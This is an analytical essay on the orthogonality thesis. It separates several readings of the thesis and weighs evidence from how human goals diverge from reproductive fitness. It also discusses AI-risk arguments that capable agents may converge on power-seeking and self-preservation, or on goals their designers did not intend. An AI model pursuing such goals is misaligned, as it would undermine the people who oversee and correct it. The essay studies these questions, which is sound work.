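# The orthogonality thesis and the evidence from human goals

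## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that name in 2012, and most of the debate since then has been about artificial minds more intelligent than people. If the thesis is true, a machine could be a superb scientist and strategist and care only about how many paperclips exist. The rival view, convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same final goal, or with one of a few. The hopeful version of convergence is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out good without anyone having to make it good.

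People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims of very different strength. Evidence that settles one can leave the others open, so the exact wording matters.

### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom (2012) first stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restated it as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal".

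Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", regardless of whether the ends are good. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, points out that some philosophers would call a woman irrational if her great desire were to count all the blades of grass in the world, whereas an economist would consider her as rational as anyone else so long as she acted consistently on her preferences. Bostrom's view is close to the economist's, except that he also requires great skill at getting what one wants. He grants that a mind can plan superbly and still be irrational in some richer sense, as may be true of Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday.

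The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, refusing to call it intelligent takes away none of its power. That seems to answer the objection that the thesis is made true by definition, at least for anyone who wants to know what a mind will do rather than how to rate it. Talking about a "level" of intelligence is still a simplification. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction*, treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts a mind as more intelligent only if it gains on at least one and loses on none.

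An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give the example of a chess player who captures the queen to improve the chance of checkmate. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Agents with different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, because survival and resources help with nearly any goal. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He remarks that nobody would normally credit people with a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although most people have good reason to do it. So if two intelligent agents both seek money, that is little evidence that they share a final goal.

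Sorting a real creature's goals into final and instrumental ones is harder than the definitions suggest. Häggström leaves open whether people have final goals, and his earlier *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom Framework for AI Motivations* (2019) lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four directions for probing the theory's weaknesses.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very dull mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, as Bostrom notes, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He defends a restricted version, that high-intelligence agents "can exist having more or less any final goals", so long as the goals are of feasible complexity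 and make no essential reference to the agent's own intelligence. The complexity condition excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up. Armstrong restricts the claim to high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent, so only the claim about high intelligence is in dispute. For minds that people could build, he argues only that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

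### Hume, and doing without him

The motivating belief objection, as Danaher calls it, supposes that some true beliefs motivate by themselves, so that anyone who really grasps that cruelty is wrong is moved to avoid it. An intelligent mind acquires true beliefs, so it would presumably acquire these too, and certain goals with them. The objection is strongest when made by a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover.

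David Hume's theory of motivation rules out the objection's first step, because it holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) infers from this that an artificial mind will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, and will not conclude from its intelligence that the goals are pointless.

But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom avoids relying on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. An agent might have desires strong enough to override the motivation from those beliefs. Or an agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, perhaps because grasping moral facts requires a further faculty that a good planner can lack. Or someone might build a system that searches for effective plans but has nothing inside it that works like a belief or a desire.

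Danaher finds these replies unequal in strength. A staunch moral realist will answer the one about overriding desires by saying that moral beliefs are the most likely to do the overriding. Danaher has a hard time imagining the alien system. He thinks the suggestion that intelligence might not include the relevant beliefs is the hardest to defeat, because Bostrom only has to show that skill at planning does not guarantee moral knowledge, not that clever machines would lack it. Bostrom's defense depends mostly on this reply, which leaves open whether a mind could be excellent at learning about everything else and still not learn about morality.

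Yudkowsky relies on an even weaker Humean assumption than the theory of motivation. He assumes only that some questions are purely factual and that a mind can answer them without settling any question of value. A machine built to maximise paperclips has to answer two factual questions, how many paperclips a given course of action would produce and which course of action would produce a great many. On this picture, the machine never computes anything about worth, so it does not disagree with anybody about the worth of human life, and its existence would not be evidence for or against objective morality.

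### Four claims under one name

Here *i* stands for a level of intelligence and *g* for a final goal. A pair (*i*, *g*) is admissible if it is not one of the exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong set aside.

The weakest reading, and the closest to Bostrom's text, is the possibility claim that for every admissible pair (*i*, *g*), an agent with intelligence *i* and final goal *g* is possible. The agent need not exist or be easy to make. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

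It also matters whether the thesis is about the inside of every mind or only about which minds could exist. The forum post *Orthogonality Is Expensive* takes it to mean that an AI system's goals can be cleanly separated from its core intelligence. A commenter replies that the thesis they know is that, for any goal, some possible system would try to carry it out. That claim is compatible with minds whose goals nobody could ever swap out. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. An engineer who wanted a mind that cared about diamonds would have to use a different architecture.

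Refuting the possibility claim would require ruling out a broad class of ordinary goals, because the claim covers only "more or less" any goal. A single freakish goal that no agent could have would not be enough. According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis must claim that there is a goal *G* that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also claim that a being with unlimited resources and that goal would fail to design such an algorithm, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail too. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims to make", but he admits that most of the items on his list follow from the first, so listing them makes the point more vivid but adds little evidence.

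In the "strong form" of the thesis, Yudkowsky claims that wanting a goal for its own sake makes it no harder to achieve. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky's claim is that a mind that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well. Let H(*g*) be how well a mind could bring about *g* if somebody hired it to, and W(*g*) be how well a mind with the same resources could do if it wanted *g* for its own sake. The claim is then that W(*g*) ≥ H(*g*). This doesn't imply that a mind could achieve goals the hired mind couldn't, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

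If the no-extra-difficulty claim is true, so is the possibility claim, at least for goals that an agent could achieve if paid to. But the possibility claim could be true on its own, because an intelligent agent that wants paperclips might be possible only with a convoluted, inefficient design. Showing this would refute the no-extra-difficulty claim. For example, the agent might keep wanting paperclips only if a defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might make it a worse planner. Or it might have special trouble keeping its goal when it rewrote itself or designed a successor. Yudkowsky explicitly counts this last kind of trouble against his claim, because he wants it to be true in practice and not just through a clever choice of definitions.

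The statistical independence claim is about some actual population of minds rather than all possible minds. It holds that P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*), meaning that you learn nothing about a mind's final goals by learning how intelligent it is. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that popular answers on a statistics site define the word as "not correlated", and reports two small polls of readers. In one, 14 of 16 chose the answer that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are tiny, and some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication", but the results suggest that readers understand the term in different ways.

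A hypothetical population of a hundred minds, with two levels of intelligence and two final goals, shows how much the two readings differ.

| | Wants paperclips | Wants human welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| High intelligence | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Every combination occurs, so every combination is possible, and the possibility claim is true of these goals. Independence fails badly. A mind picked at random has a 41 per cent chance of wanting paperclips, but if we learn that it is highly intelligent the chance drops to 2 per cent. (The possibility claim would survive even if the cell with one mind in it were empty, because a mind can be possible without existing.)

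Independence is also less alarming than it sounds. Whether fear or hope is warranted depends on how the highly intelligent minds divide between the two goals, which independence does not determine. In a population with 50 minds at each level of intelligence, P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*) holds exactly if all of them want human welfare. It also holds exactly if, at each level, 45 want paperclips and 5 want human welfare.

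The statistical independence claim is the easiest to refute, because any correlation between intelligence and goals in a given population would disprove it. Bostrom's own caveat that dull minds cannot hold complicated goals is enough if some clever minds do hold them, because having a complicated goal is then evidence of intelligence.

The remaining claim, the likely-outcome claim, is that the processes that actually produce intelligent minds can readily leave them with arbitrary goals. Let P*ₘ* be the probabilities under a particular process *m*, such as biological evolution or a method of training AI systems. The claim is that there is no small set of goals *S*, fixed in advance, for which P*ₘ*(*g* is in *S* | *i* is high) is close to 1. To refute it, someone would have to study the process and show that it reliably produces minds with goals in such a set. Thought experiments about possible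 minds can neither refute nor establish the claim.

In *Distinguishing Claims about Training vs Deployment*, Richard Ngo (2021) starts from the gap between possible minds and likely ones, noting that Bostrom's thesis covers only which minds are logically possible. He credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with identifying the assumption people tacitly add when they turn the thesis into a forecast, which is that making a system intelligent and giving it goals are separate jobs. Ngo's more precise version is that one subprocess builds in the intelligence and another builds in the goals, and that each can vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works.

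Whether that is true depends on the process. It is true of simple tree search, in which a game program explores possible moves and scores the results. Reversing the sign of every score makes the program very good at losing. It was less true of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose designers had filled it with rules of thumb specific to winning at chess. It looks less plausible still for ordinary machine learning, where the same training shapes both skill and goal, and where a system trained on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills. Ngo thinks a middle case is conceivable, in which a first stage of training on a huge body of text supplies most of the ability and a second stage supplies most of the goals. He leaves open the empirical question of how cleanly the two stages separate ability from goals.

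The likely-outcome claim does not depend on this separation. Skill and goals could develop together and be closely linked, and the goals could still be ones that nobody predicted. The claim also does not require intelligence and goals to be independent. In the table above, intelligence and benevolence are very strongly correlated, yet one in fifty highly intelligent minds wants paperclips.

### Any environment, or some environment

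Miller and colleagues point out another ambiguity in Bostrom's "can freely vary". On their strong version, more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any environment. On their weak version, more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment, which may differ from pair to pair. (Their "strong" is unrelated to Yudkowsky's, which is one reason to prefer descriptive names.) With *e* for an environment, the strong version is "for every *e* and every admissible (*i*, *g*), the pair is compatible in *e*", and the weak version is "for every admissible (*i*, *g*), there is an *e* in which the pair is compatible".

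They think that the strong version is false. In their simplest case, an armed villain with a scanner that can read an agent's goals threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes what it values. An agent clever enough to understand the situation would change its goal, because doing so would serve its old goal. An agent can also have a reason to change its goal under milder pressure, when it needs others to trust its promises. How much an agent changes its goal depends on how many rivals it has and how powerful they are. An agent that is far more powerful than any other can keep whatever goal it has. With a few strong rivals, it will probably modify its goal somewhat, and among many fierce competitors it may, under certain plausible conditions, give up nearly all of it.

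Miller and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could instead be described as exceptions to the rule that agents protect their final goals. They count the cases against strong orthogonality because an agent's decision to change its goals usually depends on how intelligent it is. Neither description undermines the possibility claim, which requires only one suitable environment, such as one where the agent is alone. The likely-outcome claim is more vulnerable to these cases, because real minds come into existence in particular surroundings, often with competitors.

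### What an argument about AI risk needs

The thesis began as a reply to the belief that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would be smart enough to work out what is right. A commenter under Ngo's post remembers when otherwise thoughtful people believed this. The belief is false if a smart AI that is not good is even possible. Yudkowsky uses the thesis in much this way, to argue that people could build a nice AI, and that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead. Similarly, Armstrong says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

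Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, combines the thesis with the idea that agents with most possible final goals would have some tendency to seek power. If they would, he argues, we should not be *extremely* confident before deployment that a very capable agent will lack that tendency. The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, but it can help support this conclusion because the conclusion is about how confident we should be.

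The conclusion that clever machines will probably have bad goals requires either the likely-outcome claim or separate evidence that the goals real processes favour are bad. Ngo predicts that rich training environments would tend to produce final goals such as self-preservation and gaining power, which would be a kind of convergence, but not a reassuring one. Some writers draw the conclusion from the mere possibility of bad goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* gives an example from a paper on the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes, with artificial general intelligence as the comparison. That paper cites Bostrom for the claim that the goals of such an intelligence "are essentially arbitrary", but his argument shows only that they could be.

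Critics make the same mistake in reverse. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, and objects that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms. If so, it counts against statistical independence among evolved minds and is some evidence about what evolution is likely to produce, but it does not count against the possibility claim. An argument about AI risk also does not need an absolute separation, only a real chance that an AI becomes capable without having the goals we hoped for.

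Supporters of the thesis often cite humans as evidence. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, take vows of celibacy and devote their lives to mathematics. Supporters argue that if evolution could produce minds as intelligent as ours that do not have reproduction as their final goal, then intelligence does not determine what a mind wants, and other processes may produce minds with goals just as far from what those processes favoured.

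## How far human goals depart from reproductive fitness

Contraception is weaker evidence than it seems that people do not want what natural selection favoured, because natural selection does not simply favour having as many children as possible. How closely people's behaviour matches what would maximise their fitness is also a separate question from what they want for its own sake. A person can do things that spread her genes without caring about her genes at all.

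### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer. Hagen's *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology* gives the example of the ruffed grouse, a woodland bird that hawks and foxes hunt. Grouse with better camouflage escape predators more often, so they reproduce more. If the camouflage is heritable, all ruffed grouse will have it after many generations, even if no grouse wants camouflage.

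A gene variant can also spread by making its carrier help relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same variant. Inclusive genetic fitness covers both routes. It is an organism's effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. Hamilton's rule is

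*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is how closely the two are related.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains that *r* counts only the gene variants that differ from person to person, not all the genes that two organisms share. People share about 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees, but a variant that everyone in a population already has can't become more common. Your sister is related to you by one half because she has a 50 per cent chance of sharing any variant you carry that not everyone has.

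Suppose a woman gives up one child of her own to help her sister raise three children who would not otherwise have existed. Then *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = 1/2, so *rb* = 1.5, which is more than *c*, and selection favours helping. Counting expected copies of a rare variant that the woman carries gives the same result. Her own child would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it, and each niece or nephew has a 1/4 chance, so she gives up 0.5 copies and gains 0.75. If her help had produced only one extra niece, she would have gained only 0.25. For selection to favour helping a first cousin, for whom *r* is 1/8, her help would have to produce more than eight extra children for each child she gave up.

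So a childless person can have high inclusive fitness, and the parent of a very large family can have low fitness. Mace's *When not to have another baby* points out that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) describes two trade-offs that explain why. Energy that a parent spends on reproducing now can't be used to survive and reproduce later, and the more children a parent with fixed resources has, the less each child gets. A mother who bears four children and raises three to adulthood has done better than one who bears eight and raises two. Many birds adjust the number of eggs they lay to the conditions, in ways that tend to maximise the number of surviving young. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008)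 found evidence of a similar trade-off in people, using church registers that recorded three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

A single person's family size is also weak evidence of fitness because so much of it depends on luck. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. Calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that it spread because it did better than the alternatives. If lightning kills a well-camouflaged grouse before it breeds, its feathers are still an adaptation. By the same reasoning, one celibate priest or childless mathematician is poor evidence about whether human behaviour maximises fitness. We need to compare many people and count their later descendants.

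### How selection produces proxy goals

The taste for sweet food shows how selection can leave people wanting something other than fitness. Some of our distant ancestors enjoyed ripe fruit a little more than others, partly because of their genes. Calories were scarce, so those who sought out fruit were more likely to survive and have children. Over many generations the taste spread through the population, although nobody knew why sugar was useful.

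The pleasure helped animals learn in a way that reproduction itself could not have. Yudkowsky explains that a reward such as a sweet taste is closely connected to what an animal has just done and only distantly to its reproduction. An animal can learn within a day which trees have the best apples, but it can't learn much from the fact that apples eaten in autumn helped it to have offspring the next summer.

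When human ancestors became able to make elaborate plans, they planned how to get more of what they already enjoyed. They could not have planned to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept before the twentieth century. Intelligence made people far better at getting sugar, sex and status, and they kept wanting these things for their own sake.

People's surroundings have changed much faster than their drives. According to Kaplan and colleagues, human ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers for more than two million years, whereas agriculture began only 10,000 years ago and an economy of wage labour and mass consumer goods is about 150 years old. A drive that no longer helps people reproduce stays in the population unless those with less of it leave more descendants, and even then selection takes many generations to remove it. People with plenty to eat, for example, still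 have a strong taste for sugar.

A proxy goal is one that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions and that people pursue for its own sake, whether or not the correlation still holds. As Tooby and Cosmides (1995) put it in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If our tastes tracked fitness, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the example of ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, and which we like more for that reason.

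An organism's behaviour in new conditions can show whether it is maximising fitness or only executing adaptations. In a stable environment, it may be impossible to tell the two apart by watching what the organism does. Someone could object that executing adaptations is simply how organisms maximise fitness, just as executing instructions was how Deep Blue searched for winning moves in chess. But Deep Blue still searched for winning moves in positions that nobody had played before, whereas people with access to cheap ice cream seek it out even when eating it does not increase their fitness.

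### Do small families pay off later?

A taste for ice cream probably does little to reduce the number of descendants most people have. Having fewer children looks like a much larger departure from fitness, and it has become normal over the past two centuries. Kaplan and colleagues date the start of the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and somewhat earlier in France. Fertility fell markedly in most countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between 1965 and 1985. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a fall from more than four children per woman to about two. A commenter under the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* puts the world figure at 2.3, compared with the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

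The decline in fertility coincided with unprecedented prosperity, which is puzzling if people turn resources into descendants as efficiently as they can. Liu and Lummaa recount a related puzzle from 1986, when Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children.

That pattern may partly result from mixing different groups. If city-dwellers are richer than country people and have smaller families, richer people can have fewer children across the whole population even if they have more children within both the city and the countryside. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* reports that, among women past childbearing age, reproductive fitness was lowest in urban areas but rose with wealth in every region. So wealth can still help people reproduce, but this leaves open whether people with small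 families would have had more descendants by having more children.

Parents with only two children can spend more on each child's education, and if the resulting advantages pass down the generations, a small family might eventually leave more descendants than a large one. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. Kaplan instead proposes that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status because these once predicted how many of their children would survive and reproduce. In modern economies, people can invest almost without limit in their own and their children's status, even though nearly all children survive without it.

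The two explanations predict different numbers of grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions in a 1995 study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and concluded that modern fertility does not maximise fitness. The children of men with large families did not have lower survival or fertility. However, the sample was not random, and the study followed the men's descendants for only one generation.

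Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) ran a much longer test in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their biological descendants to the end of 2009. These people had an average of 1.7 children, compared with 3.2 for their parents.

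Because the generations overlapped, it was not enough to count the descendants alive in 2009. A great-granddaughter of five has her childbearing years ahead of her, and a son of sixty probably does not. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each person's fitness as

*F* = Σ *rⱼvⱼ*

where the sum is over all living descendants *j*, *rⱼ* is the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and *vⱼ* is the number of further children the descendant could expect to have, given his or her age, sex and existing children. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. For example, a grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4 to *F*.

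Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. Most of these social advantages were still detectable among their children and grandchildren.

These advantages did not turn into more descendants. People from the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from the smallest, by 0.12 standard deviations. The number of children people had themselves made a far bigger difference. Estimated fitness rose almost linearly with that number, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. This held for people from both higher-status and lower-status backgrounds. Goodman and colleagues conclude that maximising fitness would have required far more children than the average of 1.7.

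The study is observational, and people who had many children may have differed in health or temperament from people who had few, so it can't show exactly what would have happened if a particular couple had had another child. The study covers one birth cohort in a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and even four generations may be too short to show a benefit of small families that appears only in rare disasters, when rich families might be much more likely to survive. The measure also leaves out help to siblings and cousins. Still, the study found no sign by the third or fourth generation that small families were a successful long-term strategy, and there should have been some sign by then if they were.

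Researchers do not fully agree. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* observes that behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrialised populations don't maximise fitness, which may be one reason they studied these populations less. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* still reports both the view that small families serve long-term reproductive success and the view that larger ones do better. Direct tests support the second view, at least for modern societies.

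Low fertility is an imperfect measure of what people want. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people have fewer children than they would like because they spend years on education and training, take longer to find a suitable partner, and discover that their fertility has declined by the time they are ready. A woman who wanted three children and had one has fallen short of her own goal as well as of maximum fitness, but the birth rate does not distinguish her from a woman who never wanted any.

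### Wanting children and wanting copies of one's genes

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, claims that selection for inclusive genetic fitness did not produce people who aim at it. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, discusses this claim. Soares says that people invent condoms, and will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food and tells them to calculate fitness instead.

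Elsewhere Soares turns this into a series of offers. Suppose someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that better serves every function the enjoyment had for your fitness, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential partners will find you dull, the person will make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Someone who valued beauty only as a means to fitness would have no reason to refuse. Most of us would refuse, and we wouldn't decide by estimating the effect on our fitness.

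In another of Soares's cases, your children are going to move from biological bodies to silicon ones and will no longer have genomes. He asks whether you would protest that this destroyed nearly everything that mattered about them. Someone whose final goal was copies of her genes would find it about as bad as her children's deaths. Most parents might find it strange or frightening, but they would still love the children. This seems to me the most useful of his cases, because it separates loving one's children from passing on one's genes, which nearly always go together in ordinary life. Adoption provides more familiar evidence, since many adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes.

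In Soares's most extreme offer, you would be killed at once and replaced by an entity that used your atoms to maximise your genes' inclusive fitness. A pure fitness maximiser would consider this an excellent deal. People would refuse partly because they don't want to die, a reason unrelated to their genes. Soares says he would eagerly accept if the replacement instead pursued what he would want on ideal reflection, so death alone does not explain his refusal. But he would expect such a replacement to bring him back before long, which weakens the comparison. Most people would probably turn down both deals.

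These are thought experiments, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do. Contraception provides some evidence from real choices. A couple who use a condom to prevent conception still choose to have sex, which they would have no reason to do if they wanted sex only as a means to reproduction. Contraception is weaker evidence about the desire for children, because a couple can use it for years and still want a family.

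Separate drives, each a response to things that mattered to our ancestors, explain human behavior better than an unconscious goal of fitness, though an unconscious goal is harder to rule out than a conscious one. Some part of the mind might aim at fitness and present its conclusions to us as love, hunger or curiosity. But if it understood condoms, it should make sex with them unappealing, and if it understood nutrition, it should make us dislike ice cream once we had eaten enough, and neither happens reliably.

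### Are humans an evolutionary success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell argues that people who cite condoms as evidence that humans don't pursue fitness have missed the obvious fact that humans are very numerous. He measures evolutionary success roughly by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to make a species lose interest in reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders became too clever to reproduce, but we have found none. Cannell also thinks that some people quite obviously do aim consciously at fitness or something like it, such as the old nobility with its talk of bloodlines.

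A commenter replies that Cannell is using the wrong measure. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the whole population grows. For example, a gene might give its carriers an extra 0.1 children each but lower everyone's fertility as it spreads, by up to 0.3 children when everybody has it. Carriers will always have 0.1 more children than non-carriers, so the gene will take over. If people had 2 children each before the gene appeared, they will have 1.8 once everybody carries it, and the population will be shrinking.

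Cannell answers that this measure gives absurd results of its own, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten carried it. He adds that selection also acts on groups and species. His critic agrees, but says that most selection happens between rival genes within a population, and seems to be right. Still, Cannell is right that the enormous growth of the human population is not much like a catastrophe.

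The argument about human goals doesn't require us to choose a yardstick, though. Cannell accepts that evolution did not make people who simply calculate how to maximise fitness, and says that a design that relied on that alone would probably have been a stupid failure. He thinks several overlapping drives worked better. If he is right, they worked because people wanted food, sex and children, and we can't infer from their success whether those people had gene copies as a final goal. A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* similarly observes that human genes have produced vast numbers of copies of themselves without people having that goal. Cannell's nobles are a harder case, but a nobleman could want heirs to carry on his family's name without caring about copies of his genes.

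In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objects to the story in which people wanted only sex, sex led to babies, and contraception suddenly broke the connection. Babies die if nobody looks after them, so people also evolved desires to have children and to care for them, including other people's. People also controlled family size long before contraception, through infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala suggests that modern people may be responding to their circumstances much as foragers did, in which case the evolved way of deciding how many children to have still works as it always has.

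This helps correct the idea that people have stopped caring about reproduction, and it is compatible with the Swedish results. If people weigh children against status and comfort as their ancestors did, and this now leaves them with fewer descendants than they could have had, they are acting on an adaptation that no longer maximises fitness in current conditions.

Some apparent departures may also reduce fitness less than they seem to. A priest who forgoes having two children can make up for it by helping his brothers and sisters raise more than four extra children. This might well happen in a particular family, but it can't explain low fertility across a whole society, because the extra nieces and nephews would show up in the birth rate.

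Status is a more promising explanation for careers and intellectual achievement. In the Swedish study, people born to higher-status parents had somewhat more children, mainly because fewer of the men were childless, but this fertility advantage did not continue into later generations. A devotion to mathematics might come from a drive for status, or from curiosity, which helped our ancestors discover useful things. It might also be a spandrel, an incidental by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Any of these histories could be true of a mathematician who cares about theorems for their own sake, since explaining how she came to have a desire does not show that she has a further desire behind it.

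### Does natural selection have a target?

Sotala argues that it misunderstands fitness to say that evolution tried to make us want it and failed. He illustrates this with moth breeding. Suppose he has 100 moths and wants lighter ones. One gene has a light variant, with 120 copies among the moths, and a dark variant, with 80. He lets the moths that look light enough breed. If each of them contributes 100 reproductive cells, these will contain 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. The light variant's fitness is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

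Sotala was selecting for light colour. The numbers measure how strongly he favoured it, and it would be odd to say that he was aiming at fitness and happened to benefit lightness. Whatever trait he had chosen, the variants behind it would have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. In England, peppered moths became darker when factories blackened the cities, because dark moths were then harder for birds to see, and became lighter again when the pollution cleared. On Sotala's view, selection favoured dark colour and then light, and was not building a constant trait called fitness into the moths.

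He concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as their children's survival, but have no reason to expect them to pursue fitness itself. People largely fit this description.

A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* concedes that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but maintains that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy for a training process that produces a mind with a different goal. Cannell's critic also defends the comparison, arguing that if we define a search process's goal as whatever it happened to produce, no result could ever count as a departure from that goal. We can instead identify what selection consistently favors, which is genes becoming more common, and then ask whether the resulting creatures want that.

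"Failure" is the wrong word for the gap between human goals and reproductive fitness. Someone fails by not achieving what they were trying to achieve, and natural selection wasn't trying to achieve anything. Soares agrees that evolution can't want things. He also says that we would not much care if it did, and it is hard to imagine many people giving up their other interests after learning that evolution preferred them to have more children.

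The premise does not depend on people failing to maximise their reproductive fitness. Natural selection preserved traits according to their effects on gene copies, and it produced intelligent creatures who generally do not have gene copies as a final goal. This was true long before modern contraception. A forager whose choices happened to maximise her inclusive fitness still loved her children and enjoyed honey for their own sake. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* argues that genes associated with higher fertility are now becoming more common. Even if that is right, the premise would probably remain true, because people could come to want more children without caring about genes.

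The fertility studies also support the claim that many people today knowingly live in ways that leave them with fewer descendants than they could have. They do not, however, support the claim that human goals are unrelated to reproduction. Most people want food, sex, status, friends and children, and wanting these things helped their ancestors reproduce.

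## What follows from the human case and what does not

People are intelligent, and they generally do not have copies of their genes as a final goal. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis often go straight from this to the conclusion that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection produced human minds, and it preserved traits according to their effects on gene copies.
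2. Human minds are highly intelligent.
3. Humans generally do not have gene copies as a final goal.
4. So a process can produce highly intelligent minds that do not have, as a final goal, what the process favoured.
5. So being highly intelligent does not guarantee that a mind will adopt what the process behind it favoured.
6. So intelligence does not determine a mind's final goals.
7. So more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

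The first three steps are factual claims, and they hold up well. Step 4 follows from them, because one actual case is enough to show that something can happen.

Step 5 also follows, at least for intelligence of the human kind. Biologists have worked out what natural selection favoured in people, and the discovery did not give them a new final goal. We therefore cannot rely on the common hope that a clever machine will want what its designers intended once it works out what that was. A hamster doesn't have gene copies as a final goal either, but it could not have had that goal because it has no concept of a gene, whereas people can understand what selection favoured and still not care about it.

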